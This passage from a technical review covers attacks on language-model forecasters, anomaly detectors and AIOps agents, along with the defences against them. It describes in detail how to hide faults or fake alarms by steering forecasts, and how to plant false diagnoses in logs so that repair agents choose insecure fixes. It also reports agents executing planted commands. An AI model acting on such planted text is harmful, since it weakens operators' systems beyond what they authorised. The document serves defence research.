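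Their explanation is that a capable model can forecast an anomaly as accurately as normal data, which keeps the error small. A frozen sensor is an extreme case, because a flat line is among the easiest series to forecast once it is in the history. The satellite results fit this explanation. When the two language models forecast single series, frozen sensors were the hardest fault to detect, with F1 scores of 0.54 and 0.51, compared with 0.82 and 0.97 for drifting sensors.

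Operators can benefit from a language model without running it on their data. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, Berghaus (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write short detection programs. These programs ranked first on an established benchmark, ahead of a foundation model built for anomaly detection. The language model never reads the data that the finished program checks, so text planted there can't influence the model, though altered readings could still mislead the program.

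### Hiding a fault or inventing one

An attacker might want to hide a real fault so that damage continues, or raise a false alarm so that staff shut down a healthy machine. If the detector relies on a forecast, the attacker can do either by shifting that forecast.

Suppose a detector forecasts the temperature of an electrical transformer every hour. In normal operation, its forecasts miss by 1 degree on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. A threshold four standard deviations above the average error is 3 degrees. The attacker uses the search methods described earlier to alter past readings but leaves the new reading alone.

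| Situation | Forecast (°C) | New reading (°C) | Difference (°C) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, no tampering | 60 | 61 | 1 | No |
| Fault, no tampering | 60 | 66 | 6 | Yes |
| Fault, attacker raises the forecast | 64 | 66 | 2 | No |
| Normal operation, attacker lowers the forecast | 57 | 61 | 4 | Yes |

Hiding the fault takes more control than raising a false alarm. To hide it, the attacker must know roughly what the fault will look like and steer the forecast to between 63 and 69 degrees, whereas any forecast below 58 or above 64 degrees raises a false alarm. Directional Gradient Approximation often makes forecasts worse but may not be able to steer them, so it is better suited to raising false alarms.

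The attacker can also raise the threshold, because SigLLM calculates it from the errors in the series itself. Suppose SigLLM uses 100 past errors, and the attacker changes six readings so that each is 10 degrees away from its forecast. The average error rises from 1 to about 1.5 degrees and the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 2.2, which moves the threshold from 3 to about 10.3 degrees. The real fault, with an error of 6 degrees, no longer raises an alarm, and neither do the six false readings.

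Making the false readings more extreme wouldn't expose them. If errors of equal size make up at least one in 17 of all errors, they can never be more than four standard deviations above the average. SigLLM can smooth its errors and uses overlapping windows, so the exact figures would differ in practice. A fixed limit on temperature, or a threshold calculated from older data that the attacker couldn't reach, would stop this attack.

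A detector that prompts the model to find anomalies directly has other weak points. SigLLM subtracts the lowest reading from every value, so one false low reading changes the numbers it writes for all the others. It also discards results from windows where the model consistently flags more than half of the values, so an attacker might hide a fault by making the values around it look anomalous too. GPT-3.5 returned an error for windows of identical values, and Alnegheimish and colleagues counted those windows as having no detectable anomalies. An operator who did the same would miss a sensor stuck at one value.

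Examples in the prompt can change the alarms too. In data from a real satellite failure in July 2022, the language model Qwen3 detected the fault on time but also raised two short false alarms. Adding a hand-picked stretch of normal data to the prompt removed them. When software instead retrieved the most similar stretch from its archive, the model raised a false alarm lasting more than four minutes. Someone who could alter that archive might be able to influence the model without changing the live readings.

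These weaknesses follow from how the detectors work, but neither SigLLM's developers nor the satellite study tested an attack. The attacks on forecasters described earlier don't show how often a shifted forecast would trigger or suppress an alarm. A useful experiment would report precision and recall separately, because hidden faults lower recall and false alarms lower precision. It would also need a detector that works well before the attack, since the attack's effect could otherwise be hard to tell from the detector's ordinary mistakes.

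### A false diagnosis in the error log

An attacker does not need to alter any readings to mislead an agent that reads telemetry. Web applications usually log failed requests so that staff can find out what went wrong, and the log entry often repeats text from the request. Anyone who can send a request may therefore be able to write text into the log.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, automated an attack based on this. (AIOps is short for AI in IT operations.) The attacker has no special access and doesn't know which agent or language model the operator uses. The attack has four steps:

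1. Software explores the application's public interface and lists the places where it accepts input.
2. It sends requests that are likely to fail, with the attacker's text in many different fields. The text gives a plausible but false cause for the errors and recommends a repair that would make the system less secure.
3. The failed requests raise the error count, which triggers an alert and starts the agent.
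4. The agent searches the telemetry for a cause, finds the planted text and adopts both the explanation and the repair.

They tested the attack on a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system, all from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for such agents. They used two agent designs, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and three harmful repairs: installing software from the attacker's source, returning to a version with known security flaws, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that the agent's repair matched the attacker's.

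The attack succeeded in 90 per cent of the 180 runs. (The paper's breakdown of failures lists 20 runs, which would make the success rate 89 per cent.) The rate was 96 per cent with GPT-4o and 84 per cent with GPT-4.1. By system, it was 97 per cent on the social network, 92 per cent on the shop and 82 per cent on the hotel system. The hotel system was harder to attack because it recorded the attacker's text only in traces, as part of a web address whose encoding garbled the text.

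On the shop, the agent chose the harmful repair in most runs, even though only about 5.5 per cent of requests left the attacker's text in the telemetry.

An attack counts as a success here if the agent chose the repair. The attacker would still have to exploit the weakness, and if repairs need a person's approval, that person might refuse. But the agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the server software.

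Pasquini and colleagues also replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard prompt injections. Each told the agent to ignore its instructions or play a role, and then gave the harmful repair. None worked, even with the application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of these runs.

This comparison supports the idea that false evidence works better than plain instructions. It is cleaner than the trading studies in that both kinds of text had the same goal and reached the same agent by the same route. But the standard injections came unadapted from public sources, whereas the researchers designed the false diagnosis for this kind of task. The diagnosis also recommends an action, so it falls between information injection and prompt injection.

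### How much did the metrics contribute?

The attacker's requests did fail, so the error counts in the metrics were true. In the one run the paper follows step by step, the agent checked metrics for network errors, lost data and memory use before it turned to the log, which was the source of the false diagnosis.

The metrics mainly served to trigger the alert, which required more than 100 failed requests within a minute. The attack still succeeded without an alert in 11 of 15 runs (73 per cent) against the agent that had been hardest to mislead. That agent had chosen the harmful repair in 82 per cent of runs with an alert, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

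In the runs without an alert, the failed requests still appeared in the telemetry, and the agent may have taken them as confirming the false diagnosis. None of the experiments isolates that effect, so they provide no evidence that altering a metric's values would mislead the agent.

Other results also suggest that text is the important channel. Pasquini and colleagues' proposed defence, AIOpsShield, replaces text that outsiders can influence. In *Agent-Native Telemetry*, He and Yu (2026) report no successful injections in 50 attempts per configuration when free text was kept separate from structured records.

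An attacker could still combine altered readings with planted text. If a forecast-based detector starts the agent, the readings could raise a false alarm at a chosen moment, and the text would then give the agent an explanation for it. A utility whose control-room assistant reads equipment alarms might face this attack, although Pasquini and colleagues tested only web applications.

### Text in security logs

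Security logs are especially exposed because they record the actions of people who may want to mislead the model. An intruder's failed login or web request can become part of the model's input.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this passive prompt injection in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. The text sits in storage until an analyst asks the model about the logs. They tested three production language models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 were adversarial. The attacks aimed to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Their success rate averaged 83.4 per cent across the models and reached 88.2 per cent. Here the attacker uses text to pursue concealment and false alarms, the same two aims as in the transformer example.

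Splitting the planted text across several log entries still worked 76.4 per cent of the time. A filter that checks each entry separately can miss such an attack because each fragment may look harmless. However, one in five entries in the test was adversarial, probably far more than in most real logs. An assistant that reads only a sample of a large log might never reach the planted text.

The model's task also affects the risk. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 200 logs per condition and found summaries substantially more vulnerable than classifications or recommended responses. That may be because a summary gives the model more freedom in what to include. This is worrying because analysts who read the summary instead of the log wouldn't see what it left out.

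Direct instructions to override the task were ineffective, as in Pasquini and colleagues' comparison. Text that gave the model a new persona was the strongest attack on classification, although role-playing text had failed against GPT-4o in the AIOps tests. The smaller model or the different task could explain the difference.

Newer models vary widely in how often they execute commands planted in logs. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as debugging agents that read cloud logs and run commands to fix problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 executed none of the planted commands, while Llama 3.3 70B executed 86.2 per cent. When the prompt told the agents not to carry out fixes, most models executed none, but Llama still executed 30 per cent.

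These rates count only commands that an agent ran word for word. An agent that accepted a false diagnosis and then wrote its own harmful command would not count, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of zero doesn't show that it would resist the attack that worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

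## Can altered numbers be detected or made harmless?

An operator can check readings for tampering before using them, clean them, or choose a model trained to tolerate small changes. Researchers have tried each approach on at least one kind of forecaster. The detector with the most supporting evidence missed fewer than one in ten attacks on TimeGPT, Time-LLM and TimesFM, but those attacks weren't designed to evade it.

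### How does the length-based detector work?

Ma and colleagues' detector, ILID, relies on these forecasters accepting histories of different lengths. An attacker tunes the changes to one complete history, so if the operator leaves out half of the readings, the remaining changes may no longer shift the forecast in the same way. A genuine history should give similar forecasts from either half.

The check has four steps:

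1. Split the history into shorter samples. A history of 480 readings gives two samples of 240 if each takes every second reading, or four samples of 120 if each takes every fourth.
2. Ask the forecaster for a prediction from each sample.
3. Compare the predictions in pairs and average the results. Ma and colleagues mostly use Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two forecasts have exactly the same shape and about 0 when they are unrelated.
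4. Flag the history if the score is below a threshold.

To set the threshold, the operator runs the first three steps on clean histories and chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate. With 100 clean histories and a rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is the second-lowest score, so one clean history falls below it. The operator doesn't need any examples of attacks.

Suppose the last eight hourly readings are 100, 104, 109, 113, 108, 105, 101 and 103. The odd-numbered readings are 100, 109, 108 and 101, and the even-numbered ones are 104, 113, 105 and 103. An attacker then moves each of the eight readings up or down by 2. The forecasts might look like this:

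| History | Forecast from odd readings | Forecast from even readings | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 101, 110, 107, 100 | 103, 112, 106, 102 | 0.95 |
| Altered | 104, 106, 108, 105 | 105, 111, 104, 99 | 0.15 |

The genuine history passes and the altered one fails at a threshold of 0.915, which Ma and colleagues used for TimeGPT on ETTh2 with this kind of split.

### How many attacks does it catch?

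For each model and dataset, the table gives the percentage of clean histories that ILID wrongly flagged as attacks and, after the slash, the percentage of attacks it missed. All the attacks used Directional Gradient Approximation (DGA). The ranges for TimeGPT cover three ways of splitting the history.

| Forecaster | ETTh2 | Northern Illinois | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0–4.5 / 0–3.0 | 0.7–5.2 / 0.7–4.5 | 0 / 3.7–7.3 |
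| Time-LLM | 7.2 / 8.7 | 3.5 / 0.9 | 1.0 / 2.0 |
| TimesFM | 2.9 / 1.9 | 3.9 / 1.0 | 0 / 0 |

ILID caught at least 91 per cent of the attacks in every case. It did equally well against white-box attacks, which Ma and colleagues tried only on TimesFM with the Illinois data. It missed 1 per cent of the attacks that used projected gradient descent and none of those that used two simpler gradient methods. About a third of the missed attacks that Ma and colleagues list did not make the forecast worse.

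False alarms could be a bigger problem. For Time-LLM on ETTh2, Ma and colleagues set the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 1.4 per cent, but five of the 69 clean test histories (7.2 per cent) triggered an alarm. A threshold that depends on the lowest one or two of 69 scores is bound to be imprecise. Even at the 3.9 per cent measured for TimesFM in Illinois, a utility that forecasts every hour would get nearly one false alarm a day. Real attacks are presumably much rarer, so staff might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

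The operator can miss fewer attacks by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. With TimesFM on ETTh2 and an odd-even split, raising the false alarm rate from 1.9 to 5.8 per cent reduced missed attacks from 8.7 to 2.9 per cent.

### Could an attacker who knows about ILID evade it?

Ma and colleagues argue that random choices protect the detector. The operator can vary the length of the samples and can average the six pairwise scores from four samples in 63 different combinations. With TimesFM on the Illinois data, ILID missed between 1.0 and 6.8 per cent of attacks across four sample lengths. It missed 1.0 per cent of sparse attacks, which alter only 40 per cent of the readings, compared with 1.9 per cent of attacks that altered every reading.

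These tests show that ILID works at many settings, but not that it resists an attacker who knows about it, because none of the attacks was designed to pass its check. Such an attacker could search for changes that make the forecasts from all the samples wrong in the same way. The 63 combinations would then be little help, because they all use the same four forecasts.

Pearson correlation makes evasion easier because it ignores the level of a forecast. If one sample gives 100, 110 and 120 and the other 200, 220 and 240, the score is 1. An attacker could aim for a forecast with the right shape at the wrong level, for example by raising every reading by 2 per cent, which would raise both forecasts by about 2 per cent and leave the score unchanged.

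Ma and colleagues also tried two measures based on the distance between forecasts, which, unlike Pearson correlation, take the forecasts' level into account. On the Illinois data with an odd-even split, each missed 1.0 per cent of attacks, compared with 6.8 per cent for Pearson correlation, and neither raised a false alarm. Operators have good reason to prefer these measures, though they wouldn't catch a change that shifts all the forecasts equally.

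An optional feature recalculates the threshold from the most recent histories that passed the check. It reduced missed attacks on all three datasets, but on the Illinois data it also raised false alarms from 1.0 to 2.9 per cent. The feature may tend to increase false alarms because histories that score below the threshold never enter the calculation. If the operator sets the threshold by sorting the scores, the threshold can therefore rise but never fall.

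It is also unclear whether ILID detects attacks or just noise. ILID is based on the idea that an attacker optimises the changes for the whole history, but DGA's changes are close to random. Random changes affect the odd and even readings differently whether or not they are malicious, so a noisy meter that nobody has tampered with might also raise alarms. The experiments can't rule this out because they compare attacked histories only with clean ones. They would need a third group of histories with random noise of the same size added.

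### Fast cycles and extra forecasts

Leaving out readings can also make genuine data look inconsistent. Readings taken every two hours can't correctly show a cycle shorter than four hours. For example, a machine with a three-hour cycle would appear to have a six-hour cycle. The odd and even samples would both show this false cycle, a third of a cycle apart. Even if the model forecast both series perfectly, the correlation between the forecasts would be −0.5, and ILID would raise an alarm.

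Slower cycles cause a milder version of this problem. The odd and even samples start an hour apart, so their forecasts cover slightly different hours. If ILID compares them position by position, a perfect forecast of a daily cycle would score 0.97 with an odd-even split and 0.89 when each sample takes every fourth reading. The thresholds Ma and colleagues calculated for TimeGPT on ETTh2 also fell from 0.915 to 0.787 as the samples became sparser.

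Setting the threshold on clean data from the same source prevents most of these false alarms, but a lower threshold also lets more attacks through. All the tests used hourly energy data or daily exchange rates. Daily and weekly cycles usually dominate energy data, so the results may not carry over to data from vibration sensors or fast machinery.

Each check also needs two to four extra forecasts. This adds little expense if the model runs on the operator's own computers. Ma and colleagues paid about a cent per call for TimeGPT, and at that price a checked forecast would cost three to five cents. Hourly forecasts for ten substations take about 7,200 calls a month, within the 10,000 that the subscription allows. Four extra forecasts each time would bring the total to 36,000.

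### Does smoothing the readings help?

The operator could smooth every history before passing it to the model, instead of rejecting suspicious ones. Liu and colleagues recommend filters as a lightweight defence in the study that introduced DGA, but they don't test any.

The available evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who applied two filters to real data to reduce its ordinary noise. A Gaussian filter replaces each reading with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving the nearest ones the most weight. An exponential moving average (EMA) blends each reading with a running average of the earlier ones. The table gives the mean absolute error.

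| Model and dataset | No filter | Gaussian | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, transformer readings (ETTm2) | 0.232 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| GPT-4o, exchange rates | 0.360 | 0.372 | 0.362 |
| GPT-4o, weather | 0.188 | 0.170 | 0.181 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B, transformer readings (ETTm2) | 0.246 | 0.266 | 0.243 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B, exchange rates | 0.465 | 0.432 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B, weather | 0.166 | 0.174 | 0.169 |

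Filtering reduced the error in six of the twelve cases and increased it in the other six. The Gaussian filter improved GPT-4o's forecasts on ETTm2 by 14 per cent but made LLaMA's 8 per cent worse on the same data. Chance may explain many of the differences, as in Park and colleagues' tests of longer histories. On every dataset, a simple linear model without a filter was more accurate than either language model with a filter.

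Filters might do better against an attack like DGA, because random ups and downs partly cancel when averaged. If DGA randomly moves each reading up or down by 20 megawatts, averaging five neighbouring readings reduces the typical change to about 9 megawatts. An attacker who expected a filter could use a slow drift instead, which averaging would not remove.

Filters are also weakest at the latest readings, which influence the forecast most. A Gaussian filter has no later readings to average at that point, and an exponential moving average (EMA) lags behind a trend. If demand rises by 10 megawatts an hour and the EMA gives equal weight to the new hourly reading and the running average, the filtered value ends up 10 megawatts too low.

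### Adding noise on purpose

*Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* presents NLTS, a method that adds a little random noise to the history before converting it to digits. It repeats this several times with fresh noise and takes the median of the forecasts. This is meant to make the model rely on the underlying pattern instead of the exact digits.

On Istanbul traffic, NLTS reduced the mean absolute error from 0.330 with no added noise to 0.181 with the best noise level for that dataset. An operator couldn't know that level in advance. On artificial series, which no language model could have memorised, the improvement was smaller, between about 7 and 17 per cent.

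The study also tested nine language models on ETTh2 at five noise levels each. Noise improved the forecasts in 42 of the 45 cases, but the gains were erratic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts improved by 63 per cent when the noise was 0.5 per cent of the series' standard deviation, but got 4 per cent worse when the noise was 2 per cent.

This seems to contradict Park and colleagues, who found that noise usually harms digit-string forecasts. Both results can hold if the noise in NLTS is small enough, because taking the median of several forecasts removes some of its effect. Park and colleagues' most striking result also came from perfectly smooth artificial curves, and real series are rarely that smooth.

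NLTS is a way to improve accuracy. It has no demonstrated value as a defence, because the main experiments include no attacker. Its noise is probably too small to mask an attacker's changes. If demand has a standard deviation of 100 megawatts, noise at the 2 per cent level is typically 2 megawatts, a tenth of the 20 megawatts that the DGA attacker could add to each reading.

### Can training make a forecaster harder to attack?

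In adversarial training, software searches for a harmful change to the history in each training example, and the model then learns to forecast correctly despite that change. If the search takes ten gradient steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

Liu and colleagues consider adversarial training impractical for large forecasters, writing that adding such defences to a pretrained model like TimeGPT often takes months of computation. TimeGPT's customers couldn't do it themselves because they don't have access to its parameters. The objection is weaker for open models with a few hundred million parameters, which an operator could fine-tune on attacked versions of its own data. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the broadest attacks on foundation models, leave adversarial training to future work and expect that balancing robustness with accuracy will be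 difficult.

Adversarial training has had mixed results on a smaller conventional network. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) trained DeepVAR to forecast ten related series together. Their attacker alters other series but not the target. In their version, a second network learns to generate attacks while the forecaster learns to withstand them.

They compared this with randomised smoothing, which averages forecasts over many noisy copies of the history. The table gives their error score for the predicted range of outcomes, where lower is better.

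| Data and attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, no attack | 0.228 | 0.184 | 0.153 |
| Traffic, all other series altered | 0.464 | 0.197 | 0.424 |
| Electricity, no attack | 0.285 | 0.215 | 0.218 |
| Electricity, all other series altered | 0.828 | 0.750 | 0.833 |

Adversarial training almost cancelled the attack's effect on the traffic data, but on the electricity data the error still rose to about three and a half times its clean level. Under another attack that altered about three of the electricity series, the adversarially trained model did worse than the undefended one (0.808 against 0.725). All the defended models were more accurate than the undefended one on clean data.

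Poisoned training data needs a different defence, because the attacker acts before the model has finished training. *TimeGuard* works during training and was tested on forecasters including one built on LLaMA-7B. Without it, the LLaMA forecaster followed the attacker's planted pattern more closely than it normally followed the true values. The study reports that TimeGuard remained effective on this model, but the method does not protect against readings altered after training.

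### What does randomised smoothing guarantee?

Randomised smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack up to a given size, whereas a test shows only that a defence worked against the attacks tried.

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, adapted the method to forecasters that predict a range of outcomes. The software adds random noise to the history, draws a forecast, and repeats this many times with new noise, combining the draws into a smoothed forecast. Yoon and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an attack can shift this forecast at most in proportion to the attack's size.

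The later DeepVAR study gives a simpler limit on how far an attack can change the probability that the forecast stays below any chosen level:

change in probability ≤ √d × ‖δ‖ / σ

Here d is the number of series, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and ‖δ‖ is the total size of the attack, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose a utility forecasts one series and uses noise of 100 megawatts. If an attacker changes one reading by 20 megawatts, a forecast probability can change by at most 20 / 100 = 0.2, so a 70 per cent chance that demand stays below 1,100 megawatts could become anything from 50 to 90 per cent. If the attacker changes all 96 readings by 20 megawatts, the total size of the change is 20 × √96, or about 196 megawatts, and the limit rises to 1.96. That limit guarantees nothing, because no probability can change by more than 1.

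A tighter standard calculation for Gaussian noise gives limits of about 0.08 and 0.67. The guarantee is therefore useful against someone who controls a few readings but weak against the attacks in most published experiments. More noise would strengthen it but could hide the pattern that the model needs. The guarantee also covers only the forecast's stability, so a forecast that was poor before the attack stays poor.

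In practice, smoothing can help even where the guarantee is weak. Yoon and colleagues tested DeepAR, a conventional network, on exchange rates, traffic, electricity and a collection of daily series. Smoothing improved most forecasts under moderate and strong attacks, but sometimes made them slightly less accurate under weak ones. Training on noisy data helped more, and combining the two often worked best against strong attacks.

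They also developed a version of smoothing for a false reading at the end of the history, where someone with access to a live feed would attack. They multiplied the newest reading by factors from 0.1 to 10. For large changes, smoothing often kept the new forecast significantly closer to the previous one. But it would also make the model respond more slowly to a large, real change.

Smoothing needs no retraining, so an operator could use it even with TimeGPT. But forecasting from a hundred noisy copies would raise the price of a forecast from one cent to about a dollar. Yoon and colleagues stress that the underlying model must forecast well from noisy histories. Digit-string forecasters often don't, so smoothing with large noise could greatly reduce their accuracy.

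### Can TimesFM detect attacks on a power grid?

A forecasting model can also help protect other systems. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) uses TimesFM to check sensor readings from physical plants. Like SigLLM's forecasting method, the detector raises an alarm when readings are too far from the predictions. It needs a short stretch of clean data to learn the usual size of the prediction errors. It leaves readings that raise an alarm out of the history used for later predictions.

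Operators often use a detector built on a mathematical model of the plant, but an attacker who knows that model can calculate false readings that stay just below the detector's threshold. Anand and colleagues tested whether TimesFM, as a second line of defence, would catch such readings. They simulated a weight on a spring and a standard test grid with 14 connection points, 20 power lines and 34 sensors.

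In both simulations, TimesFM detected the attacks that the plant-model detector missed. It also did better against replay attacks, in which the attacker records normal readings and plays them back while the plant does something else. In the grid simulation, the plant-model detector raised alarms only at the start of the replay, while TimesFM raised them throughout. In the spring simulation, TimesFM's false-alarm rate was 0.5 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for the plant-model detector.

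In a further test, the attacker could query the TimesFM detector and search for readings that would pass both it and the conventional detector. On the spring with a single sensor, the attacker could shift the operator's estimate of the spring's state by only 0.007 on average, compared with 0.637 when only the conventional detector had to be evaded.

Anand and colleagues call this test preliminary. It used ten trials and gave the attacker only 20 rounds of search. TimesFM's parameters are public, so a real attacker could use gradients instead of queries. An early version of the model was very vulnerable to gradient attacks. Simulated plants also produce cleaner data than real ones, and Chronos was poor at detecting anomalies in real industrial data.

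TimesFM's predictions can also replace readings that the operator no longer trusts. When the attacker controlled the spring's only sensor, using the predictions instead gave a more accurate estimate of the spring's state. A spring without friction repeats the same motion forever, so it is unusually easy to predict. Predictions for a grid would probably become less accurate as conditions changed.

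### Which defences have faced an attacker who knew about them?

Researchers have broken many published defences in image recognition by designing attacks around them, so it is important to test forecasting defences in the same way. Two defences are marked as unclear because their experiments are described without stating whether the attacker targeted the defended model or the original one.

| Defence | Tested on | Did the attacker know about it? |
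|---|---|---|
| ILID | TimeGPT, Time-LLM, TimesFM | No; no attack tried to pass the check |
| Gaussian and EMA filters | GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.1 70B | No attacker |
| Noise injection (NLTS) | Nine general language models | No attacker in the main experiments |
| Adversarial training | DeepVAR | Unclear |
| Randomised smoothing | DeepAR, DeepVAR | Unclear, but the guarantee covers any attack of limited size |
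| TimesFM as a plant detector | Simulated spring and power grid | Yes, in ten trials on the spring |

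## Can the text a forecaster reads be made safe?

Defences against altered readings do not cover the staff notes, news and labels that may be in the same prompt. An operator can stop most planted instructions from affecting a forecast, because nearly all of a forecaster's inputs and outputs should be numbers, which ordinary software can check. False reports that look genuine are much harder to stop.

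### One stream of tokens

Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL, the language used to query databases. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command, so a visitor can run their own command by typing SQL. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries. The programmer writes the command in advance, with a blank for the visitor's text, and the database never interprets whatever fills the blank as a command.

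Language models have no equivalent cure, according to David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the earlier ones, whoever wrote them. In a digit-string forecaster, the operator's request for 48 values, the 96 readings and a note about a steelworks form a single sequence. Training and markers can make the model more likely to treat the note as data, but they can't guarantee it. David C thinks that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advises them to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled:

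- Limit what the system can do with fixed rules that don't depend on a language model.
- When a model reads an outsider's text, give it no more privileges than that outsider has.
- Mark outside text as data, which makes attacks harder.
- Log inputs, outputs and tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts.
- Be wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword, and of products that promise to stop prompt injection.

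If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable. A utility could realistically use a forecaster that takes only numbers, since real-world text reduced the error by only 2.6 per cent in tests by Ram and colleagues.

### A pipeline that keeps text and numbers apart

A general assistant has to accept any text and may answer in any form. A demand forecaster needs 96 hourly readings and should return 48 numbers. A utility with average demand of 1,000 megawatts could use these checks:

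| Stage | Check | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Exactly 96 rows, one hour apart, each a plain number between 0 and 1,600 megawatts | Sentences in a value field; extra rows that crowd out the history |
| Labels | The series name becomes a code, and the unit must be on a fixed list | Instructions hidden in a device name or unit |
| Notes and news | A separate model turns each item into a record with an event type, site, start, end and change in demand | Free text reaching the forecaster |
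| Forecast | Exactly 48 numbers between 0 and 1,600 megawatts | Messages, refusals and absurd values |
| Comparison | The forecast differs from a simple baseline by no more than 100 megawatts on average | Flat lines and very large shifts |

An attacker can still inject instructions into the model that reads the notes, but that model can only fill in a form. The software accepts only sites on the utility's own list and caps each change at the site's known consumption. If the steelworks never uses more than 80 megawatts, a note about it can lower the forecast by at most about 80 megawatts. The forecaster receives the record as a numerical covariate, without the note's wording.

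The baseline could repeat demand from the same hour a week earlier. Suppose it normally differs from the forecast by 40 megawatts on average. A planted flat line at 600 megawatts would differ by about 400, and the software would hold it for review. If a false notice lowered every hour of the forecast by 80 megawatts, the average difference would be about 80 and the forecast would pass. The check would also hold some correct forecasts, for example before a public holiday when demand will be 150 megawatts lower.

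A more precise check would be to run the forecaster twice, once with the event record and once without it. The difference between the two forecasts is the whole effect of the text, so the operator can cap that difference without penalising a forecast that has correctly allowed for the weather.

All of these checks are good practice, but their effectiveness as defences hasn't been measured. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*. They tested language models that sort news articles by topic, and point out that rejecting answers outside the list of allowed topics doesn't help, because the attacker's answer is also on the list. Similarly, 48 plausible but wrong values would pass a format check.

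They also tried an alarm for low-confidence answers. When set to flag about 5 per cent of clean articles, it missed between 36 and 73 per cent of the answers that a simple planted note had changed. A utility that relies on unusually wide prediction ranges to reveal tampering could also miss it.

Asking another language model for a second opinion was no better. When the most effective note misled one model, a second gave the same wrong topic 99 to 100 per cent of the time. Of two models that can only choose among fixed options, one repeated the wrong topic in 74 to 75 per cent of cases, but the other in only 10 to 12 per cent. This supports comparing a forecast with one made very differently, such as by a formula that repeats last week's demand, which doesn't read notes and so can't be misled by them.

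Some operators will still want to put notes directly in the prompt, and how they mark those notes affects how often an attack succeeds. Yao and colleagues placed markers around the article and added rules stating that everything between them was data. When they sent these rules as a system message, the part of a request reserved for the developer, the most effective note changed only 1 to 3 per cent of answers, instead of nearly all. When they placed the same rules after the question, the note still changed 33 per cent of one model's answers. A brief warning that the article was untrusted did not stop the attack on any of the three language models.

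### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

AIOpsShield applies the same idea to computer systems and, unlike the forecasting pipeline, has faced real attacks. Pasquini and colleagues designed it to stop their own attack, which misled repair agents by planting false diagnoses in error logs. It relies on three features of telemetry: an application can produce only a limited range of entries, which its operator can list before deployment; most entries follow a fixed pattern; and text supplied by users rarely helps to find a fault.

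The operator prepares the defence before switching on the agent:

1. Software lists the places where the application accepts outside input, and staff add any that it missed.
2. It sends faulty requests that contain a unique marker string where an attacker would put a false diagnosis.
3. It searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including encoded versions of it. Any field that contains the marker is one that outsiders can write to.
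4. A language model writes a template for each affected entry, which separates the fixed wording from the variable fields. Software tests the template on entries filled with random characters and returns it for correction if it fails. Strictly structured entries don't need this step, because software can derive their templates directly.

At this stage, all the input to the language model that writes the templates comes from the operator's own tests, so the model never receives an attacker's text.

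Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield intercepts the telemetry and replaces the contents of every untrusted field with a neutral label. For example, if the username in a failed login contains a paragraph of false diagnosis, the agent receives a record of a failed login by User#12. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still attribute fifty failures to one user. Staff can still read the original log.

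The preparation produced 228 templates for the three test applications: 132 for the online shop, 84 for the social network and 12 for the hotel system. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks. None succeeded with the defence in place, compared with 90 per cent without it.

To test whether AIOpsShield interferes with normal work, an agent using GPT-4.1 attempted twelve tasks from the AIOpsLab benchmark with no attack, three times each with and without the defence. It completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. That difference could easily be chance, but the test is rather weak. The agent failed five of the tasks every time with or without the defence, so those tasks couldn't reveal any harm. Judging by their names, all twelve tasks involve two faults, a wrong network port and an unregistered database user, and neither seems to require reading what a visitor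 typed. A service that crashes on one unusual character in a request would be a harder test, because AIOpsShield would hide that character from the agent.

The defence also depends on how thorough the preparation was. An attacker who finds an input that the software and staff both missed can still plant text, and a later update to the application could add new log messages that have no template. Some telemetry may have no regular structure to match. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that people check the templates, since the method can't guarantee they are correct. AIOpsShield doesn't protect an agent if an attacker has compromised its tools or other sources of information. An attacker can also still set off an alert, because the failed requests raise the error count, although the agent will no longer find the false explanation.

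This approach should transfer well to series names, device names and similar labels in a forecasting prompt, because the forecaster loses little if "Substation 14" becomes "Series 3". It doesn't work for an outsider's note about a steelworks closure, because the text of the note is the information the operator wants. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, a 2026 paper, reports a similar problem in general-purpose agents. Cleaning untrusted fields lowered the success of attacks but made the agents much less useful, because it damaged web addresses and file paths that they need for ordinary tasks.

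### Training models to ignore planted instructions

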